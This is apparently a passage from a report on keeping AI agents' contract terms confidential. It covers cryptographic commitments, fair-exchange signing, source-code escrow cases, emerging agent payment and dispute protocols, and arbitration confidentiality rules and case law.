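Once the arbitrator has rebuilt the key, however, one machine holds a complete copy of it. If the supplier had sealed all its customer contracts under that key, opening one would expose the rest, so each contract needs its own key. Threshold encryption avoids rebuilding the key. Each holder uses its share to do part of the decryption, and the arbitrator combines the partial results. Brzuska, Klooß and Woo (2025) note that NIST, the US standards agency, is working on standards for such methods, but that researchers still define their security in different ways.

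### Calling a third party only when something goes wrong

Leaving the arbitrator out unless there is a dispute resembles an older idea in cryptography, optimistic fair exchange, which began with the problem of signing. If the buyer's agent signs first, the supplier's agent could hold on to the signed offer and look for a better one while the buyer remains bound. The two could send everything through a trusted third party, but that party would have to handle every deal. In *Optimistic Fair Exchange of Digital Signatures*, Asokan, Shoup and Waidner designed a method that needs the third party only if one side cheats or its computer crashes.

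Asokan's thesis sets out a version for contracts. In the labelling case, it would take four messages:

1. The buyer's agent signs the contract, together with the hash of a secret number, and sends both.
2. The supplier's agent signs that message, adds the hash of its own secret number, and sends it back.
3. The buyer's agent reveals its number.
4. The supplier's agent reveals its number.

The contract is valid once the agents have exchanged both signatures and both numbers. If the supplier's agent never answers the first message, the buyer's agent can ask the third party to cancel, and the third party will then refuse to complete the deal. If either agent stops responding after both have signed, the other can send the two signed messages to the third party, which countersigns them to create a valid substitute contract. The third party acts on whichever request reaches it first.

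Earlier versions relied on a deadline, which was hard to set. If it was too short, an honest party could miss its chance to get help, and if it was too long, the other party had to wait without knowing whether it had a deal. Asokan's version lets either side finish whenever it likes, as long as its messages to the third party eventually arrive. It also gives some protection against a dishonest third party. If the third party cancels a deal for one side and completes it for the other, its two signatures prove the misconduct, but there is no such proof if it doesn't answer at all.

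In the thesis, the third party receives the contract text along with the signatures. The third party does not need to understand the text, so the agents could probably replace it with the commitment C and keep the terms private even when the signing goes wrong.

Researchers who later checked the method with an automated tool found that a malicious participant could produce inconsistent versions of the contract or reuse old messages, and they proposed repairs. Others proved that in any protocol of this type, a party that would rather wait than call the third party is at some disadvantage against a strategic opponent. For example, a buyer's agent that waits for a reply may give the supplier's agent time to decide whether to go ahead with the deal.

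*Optimistic fair exchange* (Schunter, 2000) describes a third party that steps in when the participants "cheat or disagree". In contract signing, the third party can settle a dispute by checking the signatures and which request came first. Deciding whether a dispute justifies opening a sealed contract can take much more judgment.

### Choosing the condition for release

Software companies have faced this problem for decades. A customer that depends on a program wants its source code, the version programmers can read and change, in case the supplier stops maintaining it. The supplier doesn't want to reveal the code but can leave it with a neutral company, an arrangement called source-code escrow. According to SCL's *Investing in business continuity*, the usual condition for release is that the supplier has become unwilling or unable to maintain and support the program.

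The supplier can often block a release, at least for a while. Law Insider's *Contrary Instructions* reproduces a standard clause that gives the supplier ten business days to declare in writing that the release condition has not occurred or that it has fixed the problem. If it does, the escrow company keeps the code until both sides agree, they resolve the dispute under the contract, or a court issues an order. This protects the supplier against an unjustified release, but the customer may need to win a dispute before it gets the code.

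The Singapore High Court case *Astrata (Singapore) Pte Ltd v Tridex Technologies Pte Ltd and another* (2010) shows how badly this can go. It concerned a contract worth about $95.6 million for electronic vehicle license plates. Astrata, the supplier, had left its source code and engineering diagrams with an escrow company, Portcullis. Tridex, the customer, could have them in certain cases, including if Astrata or its American parent made an arrangement to benefit its creditors or went into liquidation, "save for the purpose of a genuine amalgamation or reconstruction".

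The parent then reorganized under Chapter 11 of US bankruptcy law, which lets a company restructure its debts and stay in business. Tridex gave notice in February 2010 that the condition had been met. Astrata objected four days later, and Portcullis asked the court to decide.

The parties agreed on the clause's wording but disagreed about whether the exception at the end covered both halves of the sentence or only liquidation, and about what "arrangement" and "reconstruction" meant. The High Court found that the reorganization was an arrangement with creditors, that the exception covered only liquidation, and that Tridex was entitled to the code.

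The Singapore Court of Appeal reversed that decision in *Astrata (Singapore) Pte Ltd v Portcullis Escrow Pte Ltd and another* (2011), holding that an arrangement requires a meeting of minds. The parent had not made an arrangement, because a few creditors had rejected its voluntary plan and an American court had then imposed a different one on all the creditors. Tridex lost nearly fifteen months after giving its notice.

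A commitment would not have helped, because nobody had tampered with the text. Sealing only the final contract could have made the case harder, because the Singapore Court of Appeal worked out what the exception covered partly by looking at an earlier agreement between the two companies, which treated liquidation as a separate event. Agents that seal a contract should therefore also seal the documents leading up to it, preferably as separate items that the arbitrator can open if needed.

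The two sides also disagreed about who should decide the dispute. Their main contract sent disputes to arbitration, but the escrow agreement named the Singapore courts, and the judges held that the arbitration clause did not cover the escrow dispute. If the labelling companies sign a separate agreement with their key holders, that agreement should send disputes to the same arbitrator as the contract does.

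American highway departments use a simpler condition for opening sealed papers, and it suits sealed contracts better. On large projects, they may require a contractor to seal the calculations behind its bid, in case it later claims that changes or delays have raised its costs. The Alaska transportation department's *Award and Execution of Contract* (2025) lets the department open the papers if the contractor gives notice of a claim, makes a claim, submits a change order or sues. None of these requires anyone to decide who is right. The department must give at least five days' notice, and the contractor may watch. If one side stays away, a neutral observer must be present. Papers from larger subcontractors go into separate envelopes, much as a contract's clauses could be sealed separately and opened one at a time.

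The labelling companies could use a similar rule. The holders would release their shares once an arbitration institution confirmed that it had accepted a claim citing the commitment and had appointed an arbitrator. The supplier would have five days to object, but only by arguing that no such case existed or that the arbitrator was an impostor. The shares would go to the arbitrator, not the buyer, so a weak claim would do much less harm than a mistaken release of source code. Before releasing shares for the supplier's other contracts, the holders could also wait for an order from the arbitrator, who would first ask the buyer for some reason to doubt the price promise.

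The release condition, the name of the institution and the list of holders have to stay outside the sealed text, because the holders need to know whether they are allowed to open the contract before they open it.

### What can still go wrong

The agents' copies of the contract might differ when they sign. If the buyer's agent signs whatever commitment it receives, it could find out in July that the committed file has a 300-millisecond limit. Each agent should recompute the commitment from its own copy before signing. Links are a subtler problem, because a contract that refers to "the price list on our website" commits the parties to the address but not to the prices. The agents should include a copy of every linked document, or at least its hash.

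Amendments can leave the sealed version out of date. Suppliers of source code have the same problem whenever they update a program, and Escrow London's *SaaS Escrow Single Beneficiary Agreement Template* requires a new deposit after each new release. Agents could number each version of a contract and include in it the commitment to the previous version, which would stop anyone from inserting an extra version between two others. The supplier could still show the arbitrator version 1 and conceal version 2, so the arbitrator also needs a public record of the latest commitment. Informal messages, such as the buyer's agent writing in a chat that 210 milliseconds is fine this week, are harder to handle because they may or may not change the contract and are not in any sealed version.

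A side agreement is a change that both parties want to hide. The supplier could seal a price of $0.012 and separately promise a rebate of $0.002, perhaps to avoid offering the lower price to other customers under its price promise. The published commitment would still match the sealed text. Companies often add a clause saying that the contract is their entire agreement, but this mainly helps a party that wants to deny a side deal, and does nothing when both want to keep the deal secret.

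Nobody can undo an early release of the terms. If three holders secretly combine their shares, they can read the contract without leaving a trace in the published commitment, so the parties need a separate record of each opening. The parties can limit the risk by telling the holders to delete their shares once the contract has expired and the time for claims has passed, unless a regulator requires the terms to stay readable for longer.

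One holder's refusal to take part is a small problem when three of five holders are enough, but a supplier that never seals its documents is a bigger one. Florida DOT deals with this by making the deposit a condition of suing or going to arbitration, and it may also withhold payment or end the contract. Arizona DOT's *General Provisions* warns its engineers that even sealed bid papers can be of limited use in resolving claims, because the contractor controls the department's access to them.

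A party may also seal some documents and leave out others. North Carolina DOT checks that the papers are complete before sealing them in front of the bidder's representative. Alaska requires the contractor to certify that the papers are complete and to give up the right to rely on any bid papers it left out. This waiver works well when the missing papers would have helped the contractor. It would not work for the labelling company's price promise, because the contract most likely to be missing is the one showing that another customer pays $0.011, which the supplier would not want to rely on anyway.

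## What current agent payment and dispute protocols reveal

Developers published several protocols for agents' payments and disputes in 2025 and 2026, including the four below. ERC-8183 holds and pays out the money, the Agentic Dispute Protocol and ADRP take a complaint through to a decision, and the Legal Context Protocol records the terms. Only the Legal Context Protocol has launched as a standard. All four use hashes, mainly to show that nobody has altered a record, and none pairs a salted commitment with a divided key.

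### Paying through a public escrow

Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger that can also run programs. Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, propose a standard Ethereum program that holds a client's payment until an evaluator approves the work. The proposal dates from February 2026 and is still a draft. Each job is in one of six states:

- **Open:** the client has created the job but has not paid.
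- **Funded:** the program holds the client's money.
- **Submitted:** the provider has handed in the work.
- **Completed:** the provider has the money.
- **Rejected:** the client has the money back.
- **Expired:** the deadline passed without a decision, and the client has the money back.

After the provider submits the work, only the evaluator can complete or reject the job. The evaluator can be a person, a program or the client itself. Crapis and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator could decide arbitrarily, and their draft has no arbitration or appeal.

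In the labelling case, the buyer would pay $24,000 in digital tokens into the program. Anyone could then see the budget, the deadline, the job description, the time of each step, and the accounts of the buyer, supplier and evaluator. The description is free text, so if the buyer's agent wrote "2,000,000 image-labelling calls, June", a competitor could divide the budget by the number of calls to get the price per call, $0.012.

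The fields for the finished work and the evaluator's reasons have room only for a hash or a similar short reference, so the call logs and the reasoning can stay private, although the amount paid can't.

The accounts are numbers without names, but a competitor could probably identify the supplier's account by placing one small order. If the supplier used the same account for every customer, the competitor could add up the supplier's jobs to find its monthly sales and watch for customers moving to another company. The peroxide cartel had to pay AC-Treuhand to audit figures like these.

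The program also handles this dispute badly. If the evaluator marks the job complete, the buyer gets no credit, and if the evaluator rejects it, the supplier earns nothing for two million calls, most of which were on time. If the evaluator is still deciding when the deadline passes, anyone can trigger a full refund.

The companies could divide June into ten jobs of $2,400 so that the evaluator could reject two and return $4,800. Competitors would see that the supplier had lost a fifth of its fee. Crapis and colleagues also recommend turning results into reputation signals, and a rejection can count against the provider. An optional add-on program called a hook might pay the credit from a separate deposit, but that payment would also be public.

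Developers raised the privacy problem early, in a thread on the forum Ethereum Magicians also titled *ERC-8183*. One participant asked why the client couldn't release the money itself, which would be faster and more private. The client can do this if it is also the evaluator, but it would then be judging its own complaint, and the payment would still appear on the ledger. Another participant suggested posting commitments to the blockchain only if there was a dispute, which would keep the supplier's months without a dispute private.

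Later in the *ERC-8183* thread, a developer working on trading agents proposed sealed job descriptions, so that rivals couldn't see an agent's plan and exploit it before the trade. The blockchain would hold only a commitment to the plan, which the agent could reveal after the trade or never. A developer building on the draft replied that a hook could do this, but asked how an evaluator could judge a plan it couldn't read.

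The labelling companies have an easier problem, because they don't mind the evaluator reading their contract. They could put the commitment C in the description field, which accepts any text, and send the file and the salt to the evaluator privately. This needs no change to the draft, but the draft provides no way to deliver the file. The budget would still be public unless the companies paid with a token that encrypts amounts.

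*ERC-8354* (Fatonie, Firdani and Muhammad, 2026) proposes a way to keep a policy secret while proving that it allows an agent's action. The check takes place before the agent acts, so it couldn't show whether a supplier answered on time.

There is little evidence of commercial use. EtherWorld's *World Chain Adopts ERC-8183 as Commerce Layer for AI Agents* reports that the blockchain adopted the draft in March 2026. Participants in the *ERC-8183* thread ran trial jobs that spring, including one with a budget of a single dollar token. Another team put a version on a test network in May and began preparing for an outside audit.

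One participant had run a similar system outside the blockchain since December 2025 and mentioned 20,000 agents. It keeps small tasks in private accounts and settles more valuable ones on the blockchain. This saves transaction fees but makes public the deals that companies would most want to hide.

### Filing a claim and publishing the award

*Agentic Dispute Protocol* (Kotecha, 2025) describes a full dispute procedure, with a sample claim about a service that took longer than 200 milliseconds to respond. Kotecha published it in October 2025 as an Internet-Draft, a working document that an individual can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Such drafts last at most six months, and this one expired on April 17, 2026, apparently without a successor.

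Kotecha's company, Consulate, says its service is the first to use the protocol in production, but the draft gives no figures for real cases. A sample directory in the draft lists an AI arbitrator with 15,420 completed cases, but the directory seems to be only an illustration, since its other entry, "Hon. Jane Smith", looks like a placeholder name.

To start the labelling dispute, the buyer's agent would send the dispute service a filing with these details:

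- the names of both companies and their agents
- the type of claim and the amount, $4,800
- a short description of the breach
- a link to the contract
- a hash of each piece of evidence and a link to it
- the agreement to settle disputes this way.

The supplier's agent could then admit or deny each part of the claim and make a counterclaim. After both sides had sent their evidence, a panel of people, AI systems or both would issue an award.

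The agents and the service exchange these messages over encrypted connections, so an eavesdropper can't read them. The link to the contract is a bigger risk. In Kotecha's sample, the link leads to IPFS, a file-sharing network that derives each file's address from its contents. Anyone with the address can download the file while some computer still offers it. Computers on the network also announce which files they hold, so an observer might find the contract without seeing the filing. The companies could encrypt the contract before uploading it, but the draft's encryption rules cover only the connections.

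Encrypting the evidence would still leave its label readable. Kotecha's sample label lists a log's dates, its number of records and the monitoring service that produced it. For the buyer's June log, the label would show a count of 2,000,000 records, the volume the buyer wants to keep from its competitors.

The service also logs each step of the case, including who submitted what and when. Each entry contains the hash of the one before it, which makes later changes easy to detect. The service must supply the complete log on request. Agents have to identify themselves, but Kotecha's description of the request includes no rule on who may see which case.

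Kotecha's sample award includes the full findings, the reasoning, the damages and the address of a blockchain program that will enforce payment. It is marked "PUBLIC" and offered as persuasive precedent for later cases. The service publishes only awards designated as public, but a developer who copied the sample would publish every award.

Leaving the price and volume out of the findings might not keep either private. Suppose the panel reports that 72,000 calls were late, that 96.4% were on time and that the supplier owes a 20% credit of $4,800. The late calls are 3.6% of the total, so there were 2,000,000 calls. The credit is 20% of the bill, so the bill was $24,000, which again gives a price of $0.012 per call.

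### Letting anyone check the ruling

*ADRP* (Stone, 2026) describes the Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol, which publishes less of the reasoning but lets outsiders check the result. Stone, of SwarmSync.AI, submitted the first version to the IETF in April 2026 and the latest on September 4. The draft is an individual submission that no IETF group has adopted. Stone first intended it as a formal standard, but submitted the September version as informational only.

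The protocol covers disputes between American businesses, and Stone wants a 90-day pilot before any general release. The design came from a brainstorming session among nine software agents, so its fees and deadlines are proposals that have not yet been tested in real disputes.

Stone separates disputes that code can settle from those that need judgment. Code can check whether someone altered a record, whether an agent exceeded its authority or acted after its permission expired, whether timestamps are out of order, and whether outside data contradict a record. Arbitrators decide complaints about poor quality, ambiguous requirements and work that meets the specification but is unfit for its purpose.

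Code can settle a dispute over a missed service level if the contract defines the target precisely enough. The labelling contract sets a target but doesn't say where to measure it, so that dispute would still need an arbitrator. Stone cites data from Kleros, an online arbitration service, suggesting that about 40% of its cases are about ambiguous specifications.

The protocol has no dispute process for instant transactions. For the rest, the procedure depends on the deal's tier, and anything over $1,000 goes to the higher one:

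| | Lower tier, up to $1,000 | Higher tier |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | AI panel | Human arbitrators |
| Time to file | 72 hours | 14 days |
| Filing fee | 10% of the deal, from $1 to $100 | 10% of the deal, from $50 to $1,000 |
| Target time for a ruling | 4 hours | 24 hours |
| Time to appeal | 12 hours | 48 hours |

The labelling deal is worth $24,000, so the dispute would go to human arbitrators. The filing fee would be 10% of the deal, capped at $1,000. The buyer would get the fee back if it won, but would forfeit half if it lost, or all of it if the complaint was frivolous. The loser also pays the arbitrators 2% of the deal, or $480. Losing a dispute over $4,800 would therefore cost the buyer $980, and losing a frivolous one would cost it $1,480. An appeal would need a new fee of $1,500. The buyer has to file the dispute itself, because its agent can only flag a problem.

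SwarmSync keeps the list of approved arbitrators, and a random function seeded with the filing's hash selects from it, so neither company can pick its favorite and anyone can check the selection. Stone acknowledges that one operator could still dominate the list.

The fee can reveal the price. Between the minimum and maximum fees, it is exactly 10% of the deal's value, so a reader who sees a $300 fee knows the deal was worth $3,000. The cap happens to protect the labelling companies, because a reader who sees their $1,000 fee learns only that their deal was worth at least $10,000.

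If the buyer wins, the ruling will state in readable form that the buyer gets 20% of the money and the supplier 80%. It will also identify the arbitrator and the time of signing, but the reasons will appear only as a hash. Someone who saw only the ruling would learn how the companies split the money, but not who they were or how much was at stake.

Anyone who wants to check the ruling with Stone's program needs the whole dispute record, including the filing, each evidence message and the arbitrator's appointment. The filing contains the fee, a payment reference and a description of the claim of up to 4,096 characters. The program recomputes each message's hash and checks its signature, so blacking out a single sentence would make the check fail. A Merkle tree would avoid this problem.

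The program confirms that an authorized arbitrator signed the ruling and that the payment follows from it, but not that the arbitrator read the contract correctly. It doesn't open the contract, the evidence files or the reasons for the ruling, so an outside checker may not need them either.

The evidence could be sensitive even if only the other side sees it. In Stone's example, an agent books a hotel in the wrong Portland, and the customer submits a record that includes the agent's reasoning. The labelling buyer's agent might have written down the highest price it would pay, which the supplier could use in the next negotiation. Full call logs are less likely to get into the record, because Stone limits evidence to 10 megabytes, or about five bytes for each June call. The companies would have to submit summaries or samples.

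Every ruling also enters a permanent collection, indexed by claim type, verdict, arbitrator, date and the hash of the contract template. Later arbitrators must search for rulings on similar templates and cite them or explain why they don't apply. This could save a lot of money if hundreds of the supplier's customers have the same contract.

However, the draft doesn't restrict who may search the collection. A competitor that had obtained the supplier's template could hash it, find every ruling on it and see how often the supplier lost. The rulings also contain only a hash of the reasons, so later arbitrators can't read or follow them. Someone would have to keep the full text and show it to them, which would disclose the old case to each new arbitrator.

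### Keeping the terms between the parties

The American Arbitration Association and the technology company Integra Ledger launched the Legal Context Protocol on June 24, 2026. The association lists Google, IBM, the payments company Circle and the retailer Wayfair among the founding contributors. This is much stronger backing than the other three designs have, but it isn't evidence of how many transactions use the protocol.

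Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard* requires only one field, the web address of the company's terms. A company with only private terms can use that address to say that it will supply them at the time of the deal. The hash that ties the terms to a payment is optional.

Legal Context Protocol's *Private and Custom Terms*, which is advisory, describes how the supplier could deliver the June contract:

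1. The supplier's server writes the contract and hashes it.
2. It sends the buyer's agent the hash and a temporary link with a long random address.
3. The agent downloads the contract, checks the hash and saves a copy.
4. The agent accepts the deal, and the receipt includes the hash.
5. The link stops working within minutes.

If the companies later disagree, the buyer can give the arbitrator its copy and the receipt. This is the simplest of the four designs and suits the June contract well, because both companies already know the terms. But a company that loses its copy has to rely on the other side's. The protocol also allows encrypted long-term storage, or a server that shows the contract only to the parties after they log in.

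The method doesn't call for a salt, so someone with the template could guess the terms and check each guess against the hash. This matters little while only the two companies have the hash. The protocol's privacy note says that publishing hashes on a blockchain could reveal that several transactions share the same terms, but it doesn't mention guessing.

Legal Context Protocol's *On-Chain Binding Patterns* describes several ways to connect the hash to a blockchain payment. One uses a small program that publishes the hash with each payment, so anyone can list all the payments made under the same terms. If the supplier's contracts differed only in price and volume, the labelling buyer could put $0.011 and various volumes into its own copy, hash each version and search the published hashes for a match. It might then learn what another customer pays without filing a dispute.

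Another option keeps the hash off the blockchain. The buyer's payment signature covers the hash, but only someone with the original payment request can see the hash. The companies could also exchange the hash in ordinary web messages and keep their own records. The protocol recommends publishing the hash when a case needs evidence independent of both parties' records, as in some cross-border disputes. It allows the private methods when the tribunal can get those records. Since both labelling companies have copies and have agreed to arbitration, they have little reason to publish the hash.

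Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix A* describes a similar purchase, a $25,000 annual commitment to an online service. The seller publishes its standard terms, and the buyer's agent signs a separate record covering the hash of those terms, the details of the commitment and the time. The supplier could likewise publish its response-time promise and credit formula while keeping the price and volume in the signed record. That would hide the information most useful to a cartel and still let customers compare service quality.

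In the same example, the buyer's policy requires a person to approve any commitment above $10,000. The association says that the protocol doesn't block deals, although PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) says the protocol itself stops expensive purchases until someone approves them. The buyer keeps a copy of the policy in case it has to prove what its agent was allowed to do. It shouldn't share that copy in the labelling dispute, because nobody there questions the agent's authority and the policy could show the supplier how much the agent may spend.

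The protocol leaves arbitration procedure to an institution such as the American Arbitration Association, whose rules then determine who may read the contract.

### What each design exposes

| | Status in late 2026 | What outsiders can read | What the design can keep to a hash | What someone needs to check the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERC-8183 | Draft | Accounts, $24,000 budget, description, dates, result | Finished work, evaluator's reasons | The public ledger, plus the original files to check the hashes |
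| Agentic Dispute Protocol | Expired individual draft | The contract, if it is unencrypted on IPFS; findings, reasoning and damages, if the award is public | Nothing in the sample award, which has the full text | The case log and the signed award |
| ADRP | Active individual draft | The 20/80 split, arbitrator, date, type of claim and template hash, if the collection is open to the public | Arbitrator's reasons | The ruling and the complete dispute record |
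| Legal Context Protocol | Launched standard | Any terms the supplier publishes; the hash, if it is on a blockchain | Private terms | The contract and the receipt |

These designs reveal so much because they favor records that outsiders can verify. Crapis and colleagues want other programs to be able to build reputations from job results, and Kotecha wants to make audits and appeals easier. Stone requires that any third party with the record be able to calculate the same payment. Even the Legal Context Protocol, which does the most to keep terms private, ranks evidence highest when an auditor can recover it without either party's help.

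This makes sense for agents that trade with strangers and share no court or arbitrator. The labelling companies have already agreed on an arbitrator, so only that arbitrator, and perhaps later a court, needs to be able to check the contract. They could avoid most of the exposure without a new protocol by putting a salted commitment in the job description, encrypting the contract before uploading it and marking the award private. ERC-8183's public budget is harder to hide, so the simplest solution may be to pay the $24,000 by ordinary bank transfer.

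## Confidential arbitration and the limits of its secrecy

The labelling companies have agreed to arbitrate, so competitors can't attend the hearing. The buyer may still be free to tell a competitor the price afterwards, because the privacy of a hearing covers only who can attend. Limiting what people repeat requires a separate duty of confidentiality, which often binds the arbitrator but not the companies.

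The American Arbitration Association (AAA) lists AI agents' transactions among the disputes it handles. According to its *Blockchain & Web3 Disputes*, it generally runs technology cases between businesses under its commercial rules. Those rules, in AAA's *Rules and Mediation Procedures*, require the association and the arbitrator to keep hearings private and everything about the case confidential, but they don't require the parties to do so. Unless the June contract has its own confidentiality clause or the arbitrator orders confidentiality, the buyer could post the award online.

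### What four sets of rules require

The London Court of International Arbitration's rules go further. Article 30 (LCIA, 2020) requires the parties to keep confidential the award, anything created for the arbitration, and any non-public document another party produces. They must also seek the same commitment to confidentiality from their witnesses, experts and service providers, which could include the company that hosts an agent.

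Since the International Chamber of Commerce changed its rules in June 2026, arbitrators have had an express duty of confidentiality, but the parties still don't, partly because some cases involve governments or matters of public interest (ICC, 2026). Either party can ask the arbitrator for an order protecting trade secrets or the proceedings as a whole. Luther's *The 2026 ICC Arbitration Rules take effect* advises parties without a confidentiality clause to agree on one in the arbitrator's first procedural order, though by then one party may have had weeks to publicize its claim.

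JAMS, a private American dispute-resolution company, has rules for disputes about AI. These rules require the parties and their lawyers to keep all details of the case and the award confidential (JAMS, 2024).

| | Does the duty bind the arbitrator? | Does it bind the two companies? | Does the award give reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LCIA (2020) | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless all parties agree otherwise |
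| ICC (2026) | Yes | Only if they agree or the arbitrator orders it | Yes, but parties using the fastest procedure can agree to leave them out |
| AAA commercial rules (2022) | Yes | Only if they agree or the arbitrator orders it | Only if the parties ask before the appointment or the arbitrator thinks it appropriate |
| JAMS AI rules (2024) | Yes | Yes | Yes, briefly, unless all parties agree otherwise |

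Even the LCIA rules leave gaps. The agents wrote the June contract to sell image labelling, not for the arbitration. If the buyer submits its own copy, Article 30 therefore restricts what the supplier can do with that copy but doesn't clearly restrict the buyer. The article also doesn't expressly require the companies to keep the existence of the case secret. They therefore need a confidentiality clause in the contract, whichever rules they choose.

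The supplier needs to keep its other contracts private even from the buyer. Under the AAA rules, a party that sends the arbitrator a document must normally send it to the other side at the same time. The arbitrator can change this requirement, and can set conditions before making the supplier produce confidential documents. For example, the arbitrator could let only the buyer's outside lawyers read them.

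JAMS applies a standard protective order to confidential information unless the parties agree on another. It also has a procedure for inspecting AI systems, including their hardware, software, models and training data. Experts examine the system in a secure environment that its owner has set up, and they can't remove anything from it. If the buyer suspected that the supplier's servers were recording response times wrongly, an expert could test the servers without the buyer learning how close to capacity they run. But the supplier would control the environment, so the expert would need a way to confirm that the system they inspected was the one that handled the June calls.

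### Whether the law fills the gap

If the companies choose London as the legal home of the arbitration and don't mention confidentiality, English law will probably require it anyway. In *Ali Shipping v Shipyard Trogir* (1997), a Croatian shipyard had arbitrated against the buyer of one ship and wanted to use the award and transcripts in arbitrations against the buyer's sister companies. The Court of Appeal stopped the shipyard, holding that an agreement to arbitrate normally includes an unwritten promise of confidentiality and that common ownership did not make the sister companies parties to the first case.

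The promise of confidentiality has exceptions. In *Emmott v Michael Wilson & Partners* (2008), a lawyer was in a London arbitration with his former firm while the firm pursued related lawsuits abroad. He wanted to show the foreign courts documents from the arbitration because the firm's changing allegations might otherwise mislead them. The Court of Appeal allowed the disclosure. A party can disclose material with consent, with a court's permission, when disclosure is reasonably necessary to protect its legitimate interests, or when the interests of justice require it. Mondaq's *UK International Arbitration Confidentiality* notes that later judges have questioned whether the duty is an implied term of the contract, but have not overturned it.

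Australia's High Court took the opposite view in *Esso v Plowman* (1995). Esso and BHP sold natural gas to two public utilities in Victoria and wanted to raise the price to cover new taxes. The two companies would explain their calculations only if the utilities promised not to pass the information to the government, and the state's energy minister challenged this in court. The majority accepted that arbitration hearings are private but held that confidentiality is not an essential part of arbitration. Witnesses were free to talk about a case, and a party might have to tell its insurers or shareholders about it. The judges also thought the public had a legitimate interest in the price that public utilities paid.

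The Australian Parliament has since made confidentiality the default for international arbitrations under agreements made from October 2015 on, unless the parties opt out. American federal arbitration law has no similar default. In *United States v. Panhandle Eastern* (1988), a federal court in Delaware refused to protect a company's ICC arbitration papers when the US government wanted them for a lawsuit, because the company couldn't point to an agreement that made them confidential.

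The Law Commission's *Review of the Arbitration Act 1996* (2023) recommended against writing England's default rule of confidentiality into legislation, and most of the people and organizations consulted agreed. The Commission, which advises on law reform, thought that one rule would not suit every kind of arbitration. Disputes between investors and governments, for example, already tend toward openness. Any rule would also need a list of exceptions, which the courts were still working out. Companies that wanted secrecy could already get the fullest protection English law offers by agreeing to keep the arbitration confidential.

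Travers Smith, a law firm, was among a significant minority that wanted a statutory default of confidentiality with an open-ended list of exceptions. The argument for a default is stronger for agents than for large companies with lawyers, since an agent may accept thousands of contracts without noticing that they lack a confidentiality clause. But agents would not have learned much from a default about the exceptions, which cause most of the difficulty.

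The Arbitration Act 2025 followed the Commission's advice. English courts still decide when the duty arises, what it covers and when someone may break it.

### How the terms can still become public

The contract terms are most likely to become public through a court. If the arbitrator awards the buyer $4,800 and the supplier refuses to pay, the buyer needs a judge to enforce the award. American law requires the buyer to file the award and the arbitration agreement. If that agreement is a clause in the June contract, the buyer may end up filing the price and volume too. If the supplier challenges the award, even more could become public, because the judge might need to see the evidence.

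American courts don't seal these papers just because both sides want them to. In *Baxter v. Abbott* (2002), two medical companies had arbitrated a dispute over a license for an anesthetic and asked a federal appeals court to keep documents from the case sealed. Judge Frank Easterbrook refused. Documents that influence a court's decision are normally public, and the companies had to show that each one contained a trade secret or should be kept secret for a comparable reason. The supplier might meet that test for its price of $0.012, but probably not for the whole contract.

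Prompt payment can prevent much of this exposure. In *Stafford v. IBM* (2023), a former employee won a confidential arbitration, then asked a court to confirm and unseal the award. IBM paid in full while the case was pending. The appeals court held that there was nothing left to confirm, which weakened the public's claim to see the award, and ordered the award to stay sealed. The judges also objected that her lawyers seemed to want to use the award in other clients' cases. In the labelling dispute, automatic payment from escrow would avoid the need for a court.

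English judges usually hear arbitration cases in private, except for appeals on points of law, which are public by default. Judges may publish their judgments even after a private hearing, and generally try to do so if they can avoid revealing significant confidential information.

Insurers and auditors learn about some arbitrations that never reach a court. In *Hassneh v Mew* (1993), an English judge let a company use an award and its reasons, but not the witness statements and other underlying papers, to pursue a claim against its insurance broker. The labelling supplier might likewise have to show its insurer the award to pursue a claim. Its auditors would want to know whether other customers could bring the same claim against it. International accounting rules let a company omit details that would seriously prejudice its position in a dispute, but only in extremely rare cases, and it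 must still describe the dispute in general terms.

If the supplier's shares trade in the United States, it may also have to tell investors about the disputes. Companies there must describe significant legal proceedings, apart from routine ones. They can leave out a claim for damages worth no more than 10% of their current assets, but must add together cases that raise largely the same issues. A supplier with $20 million of current assets could leave out a single claim for $4,800, but if 500 customers brought that claim, the total would be $2.4 million, above the $2 million threshold. The supplier would then have to name the main parties and describe the alleged facts, but not publish every contract. Companies must separately file contracts that are essential to their business, but can black out terms that are immaterial to investors and that they normally keep private.

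Regulators may obtain documents from the arbitration institution as well as from the companies. The LCIA rules let the institution give information to the authorities to meet its obligations on matters such as bribery, fraud and money laundering, though the list does not include price fixing.

### An arbitrator who hears related cases

An arbitrator can also carry information from one case to another. The supplier might face 20 customers over the same response-time clause, with the same arbitrator each time. Its lawyers would learn which arguments worked, while each customer would know only about its own hearing.

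The UK Supreme Court dealt with a similar imbalance in *Halliburton v Chubb* (2020), which arose from the 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig. Halliburton had worked on the well and Transocean owned the rig. Both had insurance from Chubb, which disputed their claims. The High Court appointed Kenneth Rokison to chair the arbitration between Halliburton and Chubb. He then accepted an appointment from Chubb in its arbitration with Transocean, and later one in another Transocean case, without telling Halliburton. Halliburton found out and asked the courts to remove him.

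The judges held that Rokison should have disclosed the Chubb appointment, because Chubb could have gained an advantage by presenting evidence or arguments to him in a related case that Halliburton knew nothing about. But they refused to remove him, because the law on disclosure had been unclear at the time, the cases overlapped little in the end, and a fair-minded observer would not have seen a real possibility of bias.

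Confidentiality made his duty harder to perform, because an arbitrator cannot reveal details of one case to the parties in another without consent. The court held that consent to a limited disclosure can often be inferred from industry custom, so that an arbitrator can at least reveal that the other case exists and who the common party is. If someone refuses consent to a required disclosure, the arbitrator must turn down the second appointment.

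Custom can also remove the need to disclose. The Law Commission notes that in shipping, sports, commodities and reinsurance, parties may accept overlapping appointments as normal. Disputes between AI agents have no settled custom, so the labelling companies shouldn't rely on one. On the Commission's recommendation, the 2025 Act put the general duty of disclosure into legislation, including for connections that arbitrators ought reasonably to know about. Salomon (2026), in *New ICC Rules of Arbitration enhance efficiency, clarity and usability*, reports that parties to ICC cases must now list the people and companies that an arbitrator should check for conflicts.

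Disclosure doesn't solve the whole problem. Suppose the arbitrator learned in an earlier case that a similar customer pays $0.011, and the buyer now claims that the supplier broke its price promise. The arbitrator can't tell the buyer about the other price, and it would be unfair to decide the claim on evidence the supplier has had no chance to answer, but the arbitrator may find that price hard to ignore. The safest course is probably to appoint someone else for the price claim, even if the same arbitrator hears every dispute about response times. An AI arbitrator could face the same problem if it kept information from earlier cases.

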